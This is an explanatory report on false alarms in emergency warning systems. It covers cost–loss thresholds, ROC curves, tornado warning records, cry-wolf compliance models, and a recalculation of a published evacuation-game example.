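# Threat detection accuracy and the cost of false alarms in emergency warning systems

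## How a warning can be wrong, and what each error costs

An emergency warning system collects evidence of a possible danger, such as a radar image of a storm or the first shaking from an earthquake, and uses it to warn people to protect themselves, for example by sheltering in a basement, climbing to high ground or leaving town for a week. The evidence is seldom conclusive when the warning has to go out, so every system makes mistakes. A false alarm is a warning or evacuation order after which no dangerous event occurs in the place warned. A miss is a dangerous event that strikes without a warning, or with one that comes too late for anyone to act.

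An agency that warns on weaker evidence will miss fewer disasters but raise more false alarms. Weather forecasters have argued over this tradeoff for a century, and doctors face a similar one when they decide whether a doubtful scan should lead to a biopsy. Under simple assumptions, an agency can calculate exactly how much evidence to require before warning. For rare and deadly dangers, the best threshold is often so low that most alarms are false.

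### Four outcomes and three rates

A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways. CAWCR, the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, sets them out in its guide to checking forecasts, using an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
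| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate, which weather services call the probability of detection, is the share of rainy days that the forecaster warned of, 82 of 105, or 78%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by rain, 38 of 120, or 32%. The false positive rate is the share of dry days on which the forecaster warned of rain, 38 of 260, or 15%.

The false alarm ratio and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 38 days. The ratio divides them by the number of warnings, while the rate divides them by the number of days without the event. A family deciding whether to obey an order cares about the ratio, which is the chance that nothing will come once the siren has sounded. An engineer testing a sensor on quiet days measures the false positive rate. The two numbers are of the same order of magnitude for rain, which is common,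 but they differ far more for rare dangers.

The terms are also easy to confuse, since many meteorologists call the false positive rate the "false alarm rate", which differs by only one word from "false alarm ratio". Barnes and colleagues mixed up the two in a 2007 paper. Their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), also reports a survey of American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007, in which 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Readers who see a "false alarm rate" of 75% in this literature therefore need the denominator to know which measure it is.

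A fourth number, the share of all forecasts that were correct, is the most intuitive but the least useful. It is 83% in the rain example. CAWCR cautions that this share mostly reflects the most common outcome, which for rare weather is that nothing happens.

### Why alarms about rare dangers are mostly false

If a threat occurs on 1 day in 1,000, a period of 100,000 days will have 100 dangerous days and 99,900 harmless ones. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false positive rate will sound on 90 of the dangerous days and 9,990 of the harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of its 10,080 alarms will be correct, because harmless days are so much more common than dangerous ones.

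A much better detector, with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false positive rate, produces 99 hits and 999 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms are right. That is ten times better, but roughly ten in every eleven alarms are still false.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the lower false positive rate. If the engineers had raised the hit rate to 99% and left the false positive rate at 10%, the share of correct alarms would have risen only from 0.9% to just under 1%. If they had cut only the false positive rate, it would have reached about 8%. When the base rate (how often the threat occurs) is low, harmless days far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a modest false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The share of correct forecasts is also a poor measure of a detector, because a siren that never sounds would be right on 99.9% of days, compared with 90% for the first detector.

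### When a small probability is enough

Whether a 9% chance of disaster justifies leaving home depends on the cost of leaving and the harm that could come from staying. The standard way to compare them is the cost–loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to a 1922 paper by Ångström.

Suppose that leaving costs an amount C, whatever happens afterwards. Staying costs nothing if the danger fails to arrive, and a larger amount L if it does. With a probability p of danger, staying costs pL on average, while leaving costs C for certain. Leaving is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

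p > C / L.

To get the lowest average cost over many such decisions, a warning should go out whenever the probability of danger exceeds C/L, the cost–loss ratio. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the governor should evacuate whenever the probability exceeds 10%. They add that L can include human suffering as well as money, provided someone is willing to put a number on it.

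L covers only the loss that leaving would prevent. A flood ruins the ground floor whether or not the owner leaves, so L does not include that damage.

Suppose an evacuation costs $4 million and would save 20 lives if the danger came. To compare lives with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, the sum that a cost-benefit analysis assigns to preventing one expected death. They calculate it by scaling up what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, and it does not measure the worth of any particular person. At $11.2 million per life, the preventable loss is $224 million, so the threshold for evacuating is a 4/224, or about 1.8%, chance of the danger occurring.

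An alarm from the first detector means a 0.9% chance of danger, half the rule's threshold, so the town should stay put. An alarm from the second means a 9% chance, five times the threshold, so the town should evacuate even though about 91% of these alarms are false.

Counting errors gives the same result. A miss costs $224 million, which is $220 million more than a timely evacuation. A false alarm costs $4 million, so the town can accept up to 55 false alarms for each hit. The second detector, with about 10 false alarms per hit, is within that limit, but the first, with 111, is not.

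The $11.2 million value of a life used here falls between the official US figures for 2019 and 2020. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, which lowers the threshold to 1.4% but doesn't change either conclusion. The first detector's alarm would justify leaving only if a life were valued at more than $22.4 million, or if the town could evacuate for less than $2 million.

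A high false alarm ratio does not necessarily mean a system is badly run. An official who orders an evacuation on a 9% chance of danger has not made a mistake if nothing comes, since that was the likely outcome. CAWCR applies the same reasoning to fog at airports, where a miss is expensive enough to justify deliberately forecasting fog too often. This reasoning assumes that people keep obeying warnings after a run of false alarms, which the basic model cannot test.

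A town with a low cost–loss ratio may also need a forecast that gives probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Palmer and Richardson compared two products of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. One was a single detailed forecast that predicts rain or no rain. The other was an ensemble, in which the centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and counts how often rain appears. They scored both on a scale where 1 is the value of perfect foresight and 0 is the value of knowing only how often it rains. In the summer of 2014, for rainfall above 5 millimetres, the single forecast had no value for users with very low or very high cost–loss ratios, who would have done better to ignore it. The ensemble was useful to a much wider range of users, because each could choose how likely rain had to be before they acted. Evacuating from a deadly threat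 has a low cost–loss ratio, so a yes-or-no forecast can be worse than no forecast for a town deciding whether to evacuate.

### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

In practice, people at least partly choose a detector's error rates, which this report has so far treated as fixed. A detector usually produces a graded signal, such as a wind speed or a probability, and an official decides how strong the signal must be before the siren sounds.

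*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms with a test for the eye disease glaucoma. In its simplified example, the pressure inside healthy eyes ranges from 0 to 40 units and the pressure inside diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats every eye at 30 or above will treat some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones. With a cut-off of 20, the doctor would catch more diseased eyes but also treat more healthy ones. No cut-off avoids both errors, because the two ranges overlap.

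Their figures for mammography show the size of such a trade. Suppose radiologists follow up every scan that suggests at least a 5% chance of cancer, and this catches 80% of cancers and alarms 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95% of cancers but alarm 50% of healthy women, even though the scans are just as informative as before.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Engineers gave it that name when they developed signal detection theory for electronic signals. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the siren never sounds and both rates are zero, and bends up to the top right, where the siren always sounds. A detector that is no better than chance follows the straight diagonal between those corners. A better detector has a higher curve, with more hits for any given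 false positive rate. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, which reduces one error but increases the other. Improving detection accuracy, by reducing the overlap between dangerous and harmless cases, raises the whole curve and can reduce both errors.

The area under the curve is a common measure of accuracy. Swets and colleagues explain that it equals the chance that the system picks out the dangerous case when shown one dangerous and one harmless case. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy.

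The best point on the curve for a town depends on the base rate and the costs of each error. In the evacuation example, the odds of danger are 1 to 999 before any evidence arrives, and the town should evacuate once they reach 1 to 55. The evidence therefore has to multiply the odds by 999/55, or about 18. This means the siren should sound when the signal is at least 18 times as likely on a dangerous day as on a harmless one.

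The table shows how this affects the two detectors over 100,000 days, with rounded counts. The counts are based on the assumption that the signal follows a bell curve on harmless days and another of equal width, centred higher, on dangerous days. The total is the cost of all evacuations plus $224 million for each miss.

| Policy | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
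| Never evacuate | 0 | 100 | 0 | none issued | $22.4 billion |
| First detector as described | 90 | 10 | 9,990 | 99% | $42.6 billion |
| First detector, best threshold | 56 | 44 | 791 | 93% | $13.2 billion |
| Second detector as described | 99 | 1 | 999 | 91% | $4.6 billion |
| Second detector, best threshold | 96 | 4 | 159 | 62% | $2.0 billion |
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | $0.4 billion |

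Obeying every alarm from the first detector costs nearly twice as much as having no detector. A stricter threshold makes the detector worth using but adds 34 misses. Even at this threshold, its best setting, 93% of its alarms are false. Replacing it with the second detector, also at its best setting, reduces misses from 44 to 4 and false alarms from 791 to 159, an improvement that no change to the first detector's threshold could achieve.

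American tornado warnings show both kinds of change. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) plots the warnings of 1986 to 2016 on an ROC diagram. In the early 1990s the yearly points moved to a higher curve, most likely because the service was installing a new radar network. In the late 1990s they moved up along one curve as forecasters began to warn on weaker evidence, and in 2012 they moved back down it. Forecasters warned of about half of tornadoes before touchdown from 2013 to 2016, compared with 70% in 2011. The false alarm ratio also fell, but the underlying skill did not change.

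Brooks and Correia link the 2012 shift to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, though they infer this from the pattern of the warnings. A cut in the usual length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes also contributed. In their model, when about three in four warnings are false, lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point also lowers the hit rate by about two. That could still be worthwhile if false alarms do enough harm, but Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the costs.

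Such curves are hard to draw for real hazards because the false positive rate requires a count of harmless situations, which nobody records. It is unclear, for example, whether every quiet afternoon in Kansas should count as a correct decision not to warn. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, points out that one has to define some condition that reduces these cases to a plausible number. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the situations forecasters seriously consider produces a tornado. They think the true figure is unlikely to be as low as one in twenty or as high as one in five, and that the choice affects the numbers but not the pattern. The false alarm ratio does not require a count of harmless situations, which may be why weather services report it much more often.

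### The price of waiting

Waiting is another way to improve detection. A hurricane's landfall is easier to predict a day ahead than three days ahead. Like a new radar, waiting reduces the overlap between dangerous and harmless cases, but it needs no new equipment.

But it uses up lead time, the interval between the warning and the arrival of the danger, and people need part of that interval to prepare. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reviews decades of research on how people respond to warnings, and almost nobody acts at once. They first ask neighbours and relatives whether the warning is real, which researchers call milling and which happens with every type of hazard and every warning technology. They also collect children from school, pack, fill the car and lock up the house. An evacuation that takes six hours of driving therefore needs a warning well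 over six hours ahead.

In the cost–loss model, a later order means a smaller L, because fewer people get out in time and the order prevents less loss. Suppose that the town has the first detector three days before a storm and the second detector one day before. Acting early at the best threshold costs $13.2 billion over the 100,000 days, and acting late on the second detector costs $4.6 billion if everyone still gets out. The difference is about $87 million for each real storm caught, equivalent to nearly eight lives. Waiting is better if the delay would kill fewer than about 8 of the 20 people whom an early order would have saved. If the roads are so narrow that 12 would die, the town should accept the early detector and its many false alarms.

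An order that arrives too late is a miss, even if the forecast behind it was perfect. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues observe in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings* that not issuing a warning is also a decision, possibly one with dire consequences.

Agencies can ease the dilemma by acting in steps. Putting buses on standby costs little, so an early, doubtful signal is enough to justify it. Emptying a hospital costs a great deal and can wait for a stronger signal. The UK Met Office's colour scale of green, yellow, amber and red follows this logic, with advice that rises from "be aware" to "take action".

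### What belongs in C and L

The $4 million and the 20 lives are simplified figures for complicated losses. In a false alarm, people pay for fuel and lodging and lose wages, businesses close, and governments pay for police, buses and shelters. Leaving is also distressing, and for some the journey itself is dangerous. *Optimal Evacuation-Decisions* (Wiens, Mahdavian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a count for Hurricane Rita in 2005 in which 107 of 120 deaths came from extreme heat in jammed traffic during the evacuation of Houston.

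If the $4 million evacuation were also expected to cause one death on the road, its cost would rise to $15.2 million and the threshold would rise from 1.8% to 6.8%. With two expected deaths, the threshold would be nearly 12%, and an alarm from the second detector would no longer justify leaving.

A miss can lead to deaths and injuries that a warning would have prevented, the cost of rescue, the loss of belongings people could have moved, and grief. Either error can reduce trust, since people may discount the next warning after a false alarm or stop relying on an agency that failed to warn them.

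Some of these items are very hard to price, and until recently few researchers tried. Gellman and colleagues (2024) used mobile phone records to estimate the welfare cost of hurricane evacuations, meaning everything people lose by leaving, expressed in money. Kaplan (2026), in *Should We Flee?*, looks for economic damage that lasts after people return, and builds a threshold rule that weighs that damage against the lives saved. A hurricane model described in FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026) adds injuries, evacuation costs and the long-term loss of public trust to the usual count of damaged buildings and vehicles.

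The losses also fall on different people. A forecaster who misses a disaster may face an inquiry, while the losses from a false alarm fall mostly on households. Economou and colleagues therefore draw up separate loss tables for a forecaster and a householder, and the same forecast can call for different warnings depending on which table the agency uses. They complain that most operational warning systems never state their losses, and argue that an agency unable to quantify them has no right to issue warnings. That seems too strong, given how little anyone has measured. But every threshold, even one an official has chosen by feel, implies some view of how many false alarms a miss is worth, and if an agency wrote its view down, the public could at least dispute it.

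### Close calls

The two-by-two table also works only if everyone can agree on what happened. Hurricane Rita was heading for the Houston and Galveston area until it turned east over the Gulf of Mexico, and it did not hit either city directly. By the strict definition, the order to leave Houston was a false alarm, but the hurricane was real and the forecast was wrong only about where it would come ashore.

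A forecast's score depends on how close the event must be to count as a hit. CAWCR describes a forecast of isolated thunderstorms that puts them in the right region but over the wrong spots. It scores poorly on standard measures, though a forecaster could make good use of it. One remedy is to count a forecast as a hit if the event occurs within 10, 20 or 30 kilometres, and to report how the score changes with the distance. This helps in judging forecasters but does little for a family who spent the night in a car after a warning, when the damage was 25 kilometres away.

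Timing can also make it unclear whether a warning was correct. Some tornado warnings go out when the tornado is already on the ground, which is too late for the first houses in its path but early enough for the last. Brooks and Correia show that the hit rate in 2016 was 50% if only warnings before touchdown counted, and 64% if warnings during the tornado counted too. Intensity is a third source of doubt, as when forecasters predict a four-metre flood and the water rises only one metre.

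Barnes and colleagues, in the 2007 paper whose terminology they later corrected, argued that the table is too coarse for such cases and that close calls need their own category between hits and false alarms. The distinction matters for how people behave as well as for how warnings are scored. A resident who sees the next town flattened may conclude that the warning was sound or that the danger always goes somewhere else, and the official score will be the same either way.

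## When people may disobey: two models of warning and compliance

The cost–loss rule can justify ordering an evacuation on a 2% chance of danger, but it assumes that everyone then leaves. People who have evacuated for several false alarms may stay home the next time.

Two models allow for people disobeying warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assumes that compliance falls as the agency warns on weaker evidence, and calculates how much stronger the evidence should therefore be before the agency warns. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) treats the person warned as a second decision-maker, who knows roughly how good the detector is and obeys only when doing so is worthwhile. The first model supports warning less often, while the second supports improving the detector and making people aware of the improvement.

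### A threshold for people who dislike false alarms

Roulston and Smith begin by assigning dollar values to Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. If six villagers answer a cry and each loses an hour's work worth $10, the response costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The cost–loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of his shouts might then be false. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. On these figures they were wrong to stop, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy may have overestimated how rational they were.

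A forecaster with such an audience has to choose between warning at a 10% probability and waiting for a higher one so that people believe the warnings. To find the best compromise, let t be the warning threshold, q the share of people who obey, and c the cost–loss ratio. As before, people who obey a warning pay C, and people who ignore it face an average loss of pL.

The average over many days depends on how often each probability comes up. Roulston and Smith first assume a uniform distribution, in which a forecast of 3% is as common as one of 50% or 97%. The average cost, as a fraction of L, is then

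J = 1/2 − q × [(1 − t²)/2 − c(1 − t)].

The 1/2 is the cost without warnings, since danger arrives on half of all days in this imaginary climate. The term in square brackets is what warnings would save if everyone obeyed them. If q is the same at every threshold, it only scales the saving, and the best threshold is still t = c. A town where 30% of people ignore every warning should therefore warn at the same threshold as one where everyone obeys.

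The answer changes when compliance depends on the threshold. Roulston and Smith take the simplest rising relationship, q = t, so that a policy of warning at 10% persuades 10% of people and a policy of warning only when danger is certain persuades everyone. The cost becomes

J = 1/2 − t/2 + t³/2 + ct − ct².

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which means 3t²/2 − 2ct + c − 1/2 = 0, and the solution is

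t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3.

When acting is nearly free, c is close to zero and the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would put it near zero. At the villagers' cost–loss ratio of 0.1, the best threshold is about 59%. The table shows what happens at thresholds above and below this.

| Warning threshold | False alarm ratio | Compliance | Average cost per unit of loss |
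|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | none issued | none | 0.50 |
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 0.38 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 0.37 |
| 10%, if everyone obeyed | 45% | 100% | 0.095 |

With the threshold at 10%, the forecaster warns of 99% of dangerous days, but people protect themselves on only about 10% of them. With the threshold at 59%, the forecaster warns of about 65% of dangerous days, and people protect themselves on 38% of them. The average cost falls by more than a quarter, though it is still three and a half times what it would be in a town where people always obeyed warnings. Above 59%, the gain in trust no longer makes up for the additional dangerous days that go without a warning.

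Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the standard rule, because severe weather usually has a low cost–loss ratio. They suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it. The 60% may be close to the 58% only by coincidence, since they chose the assumption behind the 58% for its simplicity.

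Setting q equal to t is also a harsh assumption. With uniformly distributed probabilities, the false alarm ratio is (1 − t)/2, so compliance drops by two percentage points for each one-point rise in that ratio and reaches zero when half of all warnings are false. About three in four American tornado warnings are false, so nobody would take shelter if people behaved this way. The next section covers the evidence on what they actually do.

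### Why the correction shrinks for rare dangers

Roulston and Smith repeat the analysis with an exponential distribution, in which high probabilities come up less often than low ones, because few dangers are present on half of all days. The parameter a sets how rare high probabilities are. When a is near zero, the distribution is almost uniform, and at higher values nearly all forecasts are close to 0%. They also replace q = t with q = t^λ, where λ measures how strongly people react to false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone always obeys. If λ is 0.2, 79% of people still act when the threshold is 30%. If λ is 3, only 22% act even when the threshold is 60%.

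Raising the warning threshold helps most when protection costs little relative to the loss it prevents, the danger is common and people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. At a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, with nearly uniform probabilities and λ around 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of the standard 1% cuts the average cost by more than half. At a ratio of 0.1, the largest possible cut is about 30%. At 0.5, raising the threshold helps little whatever the other values are, because the standard threshold is already high.

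The correction also matters little, saving less than 5%, when the danger is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only to almost certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur for a rare danger. Most of the loss then happens whichever threshold the agency picks. Roulston and Smith think the Met Office's 60% would imply a λ above 1, and perhaps above 3 for extreme events. At those values, the choice of threshold makes little difference.

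The 58% depends heavily on the uniform distribution, so it is not a suitable figure for setting a tsunami siren's threshold. In a worked case from their formulas, a is 10, so the danger is present on about 10% of days, while the cost–loss ratio stays at 0.1 and compliance still equals the threshold. The best threshold is then 20%, but raising it from 10% to 20% lowers the average cost by less than 2%. Warnings have about 15% of the value they would have if everyone obeyed. If λ rises to 3, the best threshold is 40% and warnings have about 1% of that value.

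The model holds forecast quality fixed, but it can also be used to estimate the effect of better forecasts. A perfect forecaster would issue only probabilities of 0% and 100%. The agency could then set its threshold at 100% without missing any events, and everyone would obey. In the uniform example's climate, at a cost–loss ratio of 0.1, the average cost would fall from 0.33 to 0.05. Part of the improvement would come from the better forecasts and the rest from people starting to trust them.

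Roulston and Smith recommend instead that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to others. A forecaster who announces only "storm" or "no storm" implicitly assumes a cost–loss ratio and a tolerance for false alarms, and few would want to defend either assumption. Forecasters who publish the probability avoid these assumptions and don't have to adjust their stated opinion to allow for how the public will react. In an evacuation, though, the mayor still has to decide whether to send buses, and must guess how many people will board them.

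That guess is hard to make because, as Roulston and Smith admit, researchers don't understand well how compliance depends on the threshold. People watch what their neighbours do, so a town's response may differ from what its residents' private opinions would suggest. People may also judge an agency by its last few warnings, in which case the best threshold would change from year to year.

### The evacuation game

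In Roulston and Smith's model, disobedience is a fixed habit, and people react to false alarms in the same way whether or not obeying is sensible. Rigos and colleagues, two economists and a fire safety engineer at Lund University, model disobedience as a reasoned choice, using game theory, the study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does.

Their game has two players. One is an authority, such as a police officer or a building manager. The other is a single person who may have to leave, called the worker here because the numbers in their example suit a workplace. Each period has either a real threat or none. The authority's detector gives either a threat signal or a quiet signal, and the authority then orders an evacuation or does nothing. The worker sees only whether an order comes, and if one does, decides whether to leave. Without an order, the worker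 stays.

The table lists the quantities in the game and the values that Rigos and colleagues give them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| π | Chance of a real threat in a period, before any signal (the prior) | 0.0005 |
| τ | Precision of the detector | 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 |
| D | Loss if a threat strikes and the worker has stayed | $1.5 million |
| h | Chance of suffering that loss despite leaving | 1% |
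| w | Cost to the worker of leaving | $200 |
| v | Cost to the authority when the worker leaves | $100 |
| k | Cost to the authority of giving an order | $20 |

The $200 is the worker's daily income, and the $100 is a firm's daily profit per employee. The authority pays k for every order, even those the worker ignores. Rigos and colleagues allow the two players to put different values on the worker's life and property, although the example uses the same figure for both.

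Precision (τ) is the chance that the signal is right, and it is the same whether or not there is a real threat. A detector with a precision of 0.8 gives a threat signal in 80% of real threats (its hit rate) and in 20% of harmless periods (its false positive rate). A higher τ raises the hit rate and lowers the false positive rate, so nobody can trade one against the other by adjusting the detector. The only threshold in the game is the authority's decision about which signals justify an order.

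Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a real threat after each signal:

after a threat signal: πτ / [πτ + (1 − π)(1 − τ)]

after a quiet signal: π(1 − τ) / [π(1 − τ) + (1 − π)τ]

With a precision of 0.8, a threat signal raises the chance of a threat from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 500, and a quiet signal lowers it to about 1 in 8,000.

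The worker's best response is the cost–loss rule with one adjustment. Leaving costs w and prevents a loss of (1 − h)D if the threat is real, so the worker should obey whenever the chance of a real threat, given that an order has come, exceeds

w / [(1 − h)D].

The authority has to allow for disobedience. If the worker obeys a share r of orders, only that share produces any benefit, while the authority pays k every time. It should give an order when the chance of a threat exceeds

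(v + k/r) / [(1 − h)D].

The term k/r grows as r falls, so an authority that expects the worker to ignore an order needs stronger evidence before giving one.

### Always order, cry wolf or full compliance

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own. Rigos and colleagues list eleven, then discard those that depend on an exact coincidence between the values or on odd beliefs about orders that the authority never gives. Some of the remaining equilibria involve no orders, either because orders cost the authority too much or because no signal could persuade the worker to leave, but three others matter more.

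In the "always order" equilibrium, the authority orders an evacuation whatever the detector shows, and the worker always leaves. The order carries no information, so the worker must be willing to leave based on the prior alone. Rigos and colleagues find this implausible as a standing arrangement because the threat would have to be so large, and the detector so poor, that both players would prefer the place to be empty to begin with.

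Under full compliance, the authority gives an order after every threat signal and never after a quiet one, and the worker obeys every order. This requires a quiet signal to be reassuring enough for the authority to hold back, and a threat signal to be alarming enough for the worker to go.

The cry-wolf equilibrium appears when the authority and the worker disagree about what to do after a quiet signal. The authority loses relatively little from an evacuation, so it wants the worker to leave even then. The worker loses more by leaving and would go only after a threat signal. Because the worker cannot see the signal, the authority has an incentive to present a quiet signal as a threat. It sometimes does so, and the worker, who knows this, ignores some of the orders.

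*A model evaluating effect of disaster warning issuance conditions* simulates landslide warnings using a similar logic. Local authorities fear failing to warn people before a fatal landslide, so they loosen their criteria for issuing warnings, and residents begin to ignore the warnings.

In the evacuation game, compliance is low even without a history of false alarms, because the worker infers from the authority's incentives that many orders must be false alarms. Rigos and colleagues treat this as the behavior people settle into after repeated experience, but the game itself does not describe such experience.

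### An impossible example and a corrected one

Rigos and colleagues illustrate the equilibria with the values in the table above. They report that the authority always orders at a precision of 0.7, that the cry-wolf effect appears at 0.8, and that the worker complies fully at 0.9. The middle result is wrong, at least in the manuscript that the journal *Physica A* accepted. Their formula for the share of periods with an order is

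M = π(1 − π)(2τ − 1) / {w/[(1 − h)D] × [(1 − π)τ + π(1 − τ)] − π(1 − τ)}

and with a precision of 0.8 it comes to about 39. A share cannot exceed 1.

The error comes from the worker's threshold. Leaving costs $200 and would prevent a loss of $1.485 million, so the worker should leave whenever the chance of a threat is above 0.000135. The prior is 0.0005, nearly four times that. The expected harm from staying is $750 a day, against $200 for leaving, so the worker would prefer to leave every day even without an order. Even if the authority ordered evacuations constantly, the chance of a threat given an order would not fall below the prior, so the worker would always obey. By the model's own conditions, the equilibrium at 0.8 is therefore "always order", as it is at 0.7.

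The summary of equilibria contains the same error. It lists the cry-wolf outcome for some workers whose threshold is below the prior, but the formula gives a share above 1 for all of them. The text of the example also gives the prior as 0.1%, while the table gives 0.05%. With the higher figure, the authority always orders at all three levels of precision, so the result for 0.9 disappears as well.

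With the other values unchanged, the cry-wolf effect occurs only if the worker would lose more than $742.50 by leaving. The example below is this report's own calculation from the published formulas. It uses a loss of $1,200, or six days' income. The worker's threshold rises to 0.00081, so at least one order in about 1,240 has to be real for leaving to be worthwhile.

At a precision of 0.8, the chance of a real threat after a threat signal is about 1 in 500, which is enough for the worker to leave. After a quiet signal, leaving would still prevent an average of $186 in harm. That is more than the $120 the authority would pay ($100 if the worker left and $20 for the order), so the authority would give the order if it expected the worker to obey.

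If the authority always gave the order, whether or not there was a threat, the order would carry no information. The chance of a threat would stay at 1 in 2,000, and the worker would ignore every order. If the authority gave the order only when there was a threat, every order would be worth obeying, and the authority would soon be tempted to give a few extra when there was none.

In equilibrium, neither player has a reason to change strategy. An order after a quiet signal costs the authority $20 whether or not the worker obeys, and gains it $86 if the worker does. The authority is therefore indifferent between giving the order and staying silent when the worker obeys 20/86, or 23%, of orders. The worker is indifferent between obeying and ignoring an order when about 1 order in 1,240 is real, which happens if the authority gives an order after every threat signal and after 44% of quiet ones.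 The authority then gives orders in 55% of periods.

The table shows results for several levels of precision. A needless departure is one where the worker leaves when there is no threat. The last column adds the cost of leaving to the average harm.

| Precision | Periods with an order | Orders the worker obeys | Periods with a needless departure | Chance of staying put in a real threat | Worker's average cost per period |
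|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | none given | 0% | 100% | $750 |
| 0.7 | 48% | 9% | 4.4% | 93% | $750 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 23% | 12.8% | 79% | $750 |
| 0.85 | 57% | 64% | 36.8% | 41% | $750 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 10% | $202 |

Between 0.8 and 0.9, both errors fall. Needless departures drop from 12.8% to 10.0% of periods, and the chance that the worker stays put during a real threat drops from 79% to 10%. This supports the paper's main conclusion, that better detection can remove the cry-wolf effect and the losses that come with it.

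The cry-wolf equilibrium holds at precisions between about 0.62 and 0.86. Below that range, no signal would persuade the worker to leave, and full compliance begins at the top of it. Within the range, a better detector makes the worker obey more orders but doesn't make the authority give fewer, so needless departures rise. At a precision of 0.85, they happen in more than a third of all periods. They fall only when precision passes 0.86 and the authority stops giving orders after quiet signals.

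Until then, the worker gains nothing from the warning system. Whenever an order comes, leaving and staying are equally good on average, so the worker does no better than someone who ignores every order, at $750 a period. The authority benefits even before then, because it cares about the harm and pays little for the departures. An agency that judged a new detector by its own costs could therefore call it a success when the people it warned were no better off.

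In real towns, the burden of leaving varies from person to person, which would probably make the jump at 0.86 less abrupt. Even then, a modest improvement in detection may leave the authority with the same temptation as before.

### How compliance comes back

Greater precision restores compliance by making a quiet signal more reassuring. Once the detector is precise enough, evacuating after a quiet signal is no longer worth $120 to the authority, so the authority has no reason to order an evacuation without a threat signal. The worker knows this and can therefore take every order as proof of a threat signal.

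This works only if the worker knows about the improvement. Suppose an authority replaces a detector of 0.8 precision with one of 0.9 and tells nobody. The authority now gives orders only after threat signals, but the worker expects the old mixture of orders and still obeys 23% of them. The chance of staying put in a real threat remains 79%, because the effects of the better signal and of giving fewer orders roughly cancel out. Workers in this game don't keep count of orders, but one who did would eventually notice that they had become much rarer.

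At a precision of 0.9, the worker obeys every order even though more than 99% of them are false. The chance that an order is real is about 1 in 220, well above the 1 in 1,240 that makes leaving worthwhile. Roulston and Smith's simplest assumption would predict no compliance at such a ratio. In the game, false alarms don't reduce compliance as long as each order still carries enough information, whereas in Roulston and Smith's model people resent them even when obeying is plainly in their interest. A public that responds like the worker needs an honest account of the detector, while one that resents false alarms may need fewer warnings.

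Making orders more expensive for the authority also restores compliance. Rigos and colleagues note that a higher k makes orders more credible, but they call this wasteful compared with better detection. In the corrected example at a precision of 0.8, the authority would not stop giving orders after quiet signals until an order cost it about $86 per worker, up from $20.

The waste is small compared with the harm it prevents. With orders at $86, the authority's average cost per period, including the harm to the worker, falls from about $620 to $193, and the worker's falls from $750 to $396. Upgrading the detector to 0.9 results in even lower costs, $94 and $202, before counting the price of the upgrade.

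The same figures suggest a cheaper remedy that the paper does not consider. If the authority could commit itself to giving orders only after threat signals, the worker would obey every order even with the existing detector, and the authority would save the extra $66 an order. Such a promise would be hard to make believable, because after each quiet signal the authority would again prefer the worker to leave. Publishing the rule and letting outsiders check it against the detector's records might make the promise believable.

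### Announced and unannounced drills

Rigos and colleagues apply their model to evacuation drills. An unannounced drill looks to the worker like a real order, but there is no threat, so each one lowers the chance that the next order is real. They recommend announcing drills and, more generally, telling people how dangerous the situation is whenever an order goes out. An announced drill still lets people practise the route without mistaking it for evidence about the detector.

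Rigos and colleagues object to surprise drills held only for training or for checking procedures. Researchers also use surprise drills to record how people really behave in an evacuation, which helps in designing buildings, and Rigos and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the loss of credibility.

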